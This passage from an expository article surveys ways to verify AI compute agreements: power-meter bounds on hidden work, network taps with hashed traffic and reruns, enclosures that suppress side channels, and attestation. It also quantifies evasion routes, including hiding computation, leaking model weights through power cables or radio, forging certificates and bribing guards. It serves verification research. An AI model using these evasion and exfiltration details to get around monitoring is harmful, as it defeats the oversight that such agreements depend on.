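This is a theoretical maximum that perhaps no real schedule could reach. The researchers managed to hide work using up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity within an energy total that looked honest. Both figures assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared work and its number format. An operator who forges usage-meter readings to match the building's power use therefore still has a lot of room to hide work.

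Further checks reduce the maximum considerably:

| What the verifier adds | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the meter and the checked declaration | 1.16 |
| Reruns of the declared work on its own hardware, with the clock speed known | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work uses as much energy as typical AI calculations | 0.071 |
| A narrower estimate of the chip's overhead | 0.059 |

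Each row also includes the conditions from the rows above it. The second row matters most, but nobody has a deployable way to confirm the clock speed. Without that confirmation, rerunning the work leaves the maximum at about 1.

The measurements cover single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend them to a building. If the measurements applied to a whole building, even 0.059 would leave room for the work of 590 accelerators in the example. Those accelerators could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 196 days and reach the stricter limit of 10²⁴ in less than three weeks.

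### Recording what enters and leaves

Power readings are poor evidence of which model a chip is running. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, can provide better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. A device hashes all the traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.

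Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate, guarded cluster, which reruns the declared model on the recorded queries and checks whether it produces the recorded answers. The operator can't substitute other data, because its hashes wouldn't match. By the formula for random inspections, 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand.

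The design has no processor that both sides must trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the fibres, so each side can use its own equipment to monitor the other's. For example, the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier.

Someone could also hide data in details that usually go unchecked, such as the number that labels a connection or the exact time a message is sent. The device replaces such labels with random numbers and evens out the timing. The two sides generate the random numbers together. Typically, each side picks a number, they exchange hashes of their numbers, and only then do they reveal the numbers and combine them with XOR. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable if at least one of them chose at random.

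Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The operator would also have to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement requires. AI calculations can vary slightly, so reruns don't always reproduce an answer exactly, and the verifier has to limit how much information those differences could carry.

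Taps at the edge of the building make it hard to take the trained model out, but they don't detect training, since a training run's traffic can stay inside. Taps between servers could record that traffic, but Baker and colleagues list analyzing it as an open research problem, and the strongest versions of these taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Keeping data from going around the taps

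Taps fail if data can leave by another route. Hidden equipment might send a signal by radio, as sound through metal or cooling water, or along a power cable. A member of staff might carry out a storage device. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any noisy channel can carry data:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits a second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. B limits how quickly the signal can change, and S/N limits how many levels a receiver can tell apart. A 1,000-hertz band can carry 2,000 bits a second if the signal has three times the noise's power, but only about 14 if it has a hundredth of the noise's power. A verifier can therefore reduce the rate by weakening the signal or adding noise, without knowing how the operator encodes the data.

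In May 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal based on this limit. MIRI assumes that some data will escape and aims to keep the rate to a few kilobits a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, contains 560 billion bits. Moving them would take about three and a half years at 5 kilobits a second, compared with under six seconds over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link.

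The design puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with filters on the power cables and gaps that stop sound from passing through solid parts. The verifier generates radio noise inside the enclosure. Because the verifier knows exactly what it sent, its own sensors can subtract this noise, but a hidden receiver cannot. Inspectors also look for equipment that has no legitimate purpose in a server.

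Filters alone cannot stop leakage through the power cables, because they still let through low frequencies, perhaps up to 10 kilohertz. If signal and noise were equally strong in that band, each cable could carry 10,000 bits a second, and the 64 cables of one enclosure could together leak the model in about ten days. MIRI expects added noise to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits a second.

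The limit also has to apply to the building as a whole. With 72 accelerators in each rack, the example's 10,000 accelerators would need 18 enclosures. If each enclosure leaked 5 kilobits a second and the operator could divide the model among them, moving the model would take about 72 days. Smaller results are harder to contain. At 5 kilobits a second, one enclosure could leak roughly a hundred words of plain text a second, so the operator could still get written answers from a hidden model.

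MIRI estimates that parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. These early estimates come from a three-week study of published research. Nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it, and its author expects the parties to an agreement to want both done first.

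### Choosing evidence for a particular question

| Evidence | What it can show | Main costs | What it reveals about the operator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on each accelerator | Type of work | Many probes and constant security on site | Detailed recordings that might expose a model's structure | An unfamiliar disguise, or training in the reference |
| Fast power meter for a rack or building | Signs of a large training run | A few secured meters | How activity changes from second to second | Other regular loads, or a run too small to stand out |
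| Energy total | A limit on the amount of computation | A meter, plus reruns for a useful limit | Total energy use | Uncertainty about the energy per operation |
| Network taps with reruns | Which model produced the recorded answers | Storage, enclosures and a guarded cluster | Queries, answers and the model, inside that cluster | Data that bypass the taps |
| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | Little, if the chips support it | A fingerprint of the software | A stolen key or a falsified measurement |

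Protecting the developer's secrets can make the evidence less useful. If a power sensor releases only hourly totals, the verifier can still calculate a limit on computation but can no longer see the once-a-second rhythm and brief dips of training. A device that both sides have examined could analyse the readings on site and release only its conclusion. It could also record fewer samples. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with one sample in every 256, or about 39,000 a second.

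Rival states have accepted intrusive measurements before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the START I nuclear treaty, under which the parties shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

### Combining evidence with attestation

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They think each layer could verify an agreement alone if fully developed, but expect the technical ones to remain possible to evade until research advances considerably. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but how well they work depends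 on how loyal the operator's staff are.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three kinds of evidence each miss a hidden training run one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose the same guards protect all the equipment, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the operator has bribed them, in which case all three miss the run. The probability becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent. Adding a fourth sensor under the same guards could not bring it below 5 per cent.

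Attestation and power measurements mostly fail for different reasons, because using a stolen key doesn't change the current a training run draws. To deceive a verifier who uses both, the operator has to forge certificates and also disguise the training, and the disguise can slow the run severely. The forgeries also have to match the other evidence. If a certificate describes 20 hours of inference, the current should look like inference for 20 hours, and the taps should have recorded the queries and answers.

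The power check is no longer independent of the chip's secrets if it relies on something the chip has signed. The verifier needs the clock speed to set the tighter limits on hidden computation. An accelerator could report its clock speed in an attestation, but an operator with the chip's key could falsify the report, which would weaken both the attestation and the power check. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal instead. Network taps don't depend on the chip's key either. The verifier can use the queries they record to rerun declared work and measure how much energy it should use.

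Enclosures are another shared weakness. A sealed enclosure can keep interposers off the memory bus, protect the current probes and block signals that would bypass the taps. An operator who opened it unnoticed could undermine all three protections. The verifier should therefore keep some equipment elsewhere, such as a meter on the building's power supply, and have different people guard it.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also make cheating harder by allowing limits on the speed of connections between chips. These limits are meant to allow inference while hindering prohibited training. A limit set by cables and switches that the verifier has inspected doesn't depend on a chip's key. If no combination of checks gives enough confidence, the last resort described in *How to Catch a GPU* is to keep the chips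 switched off and monitor them continuously. A power meter is well suited to this because a chip can't compute without power.

None of this equipment can find a building that the operator never declared. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class accelerators, but might miss smaller ones. The thousand accelerators needed for the hidden training run would use about a tenth of that power. To find them in an undeclared building, the verifier would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, intelligence and records of chip sales.
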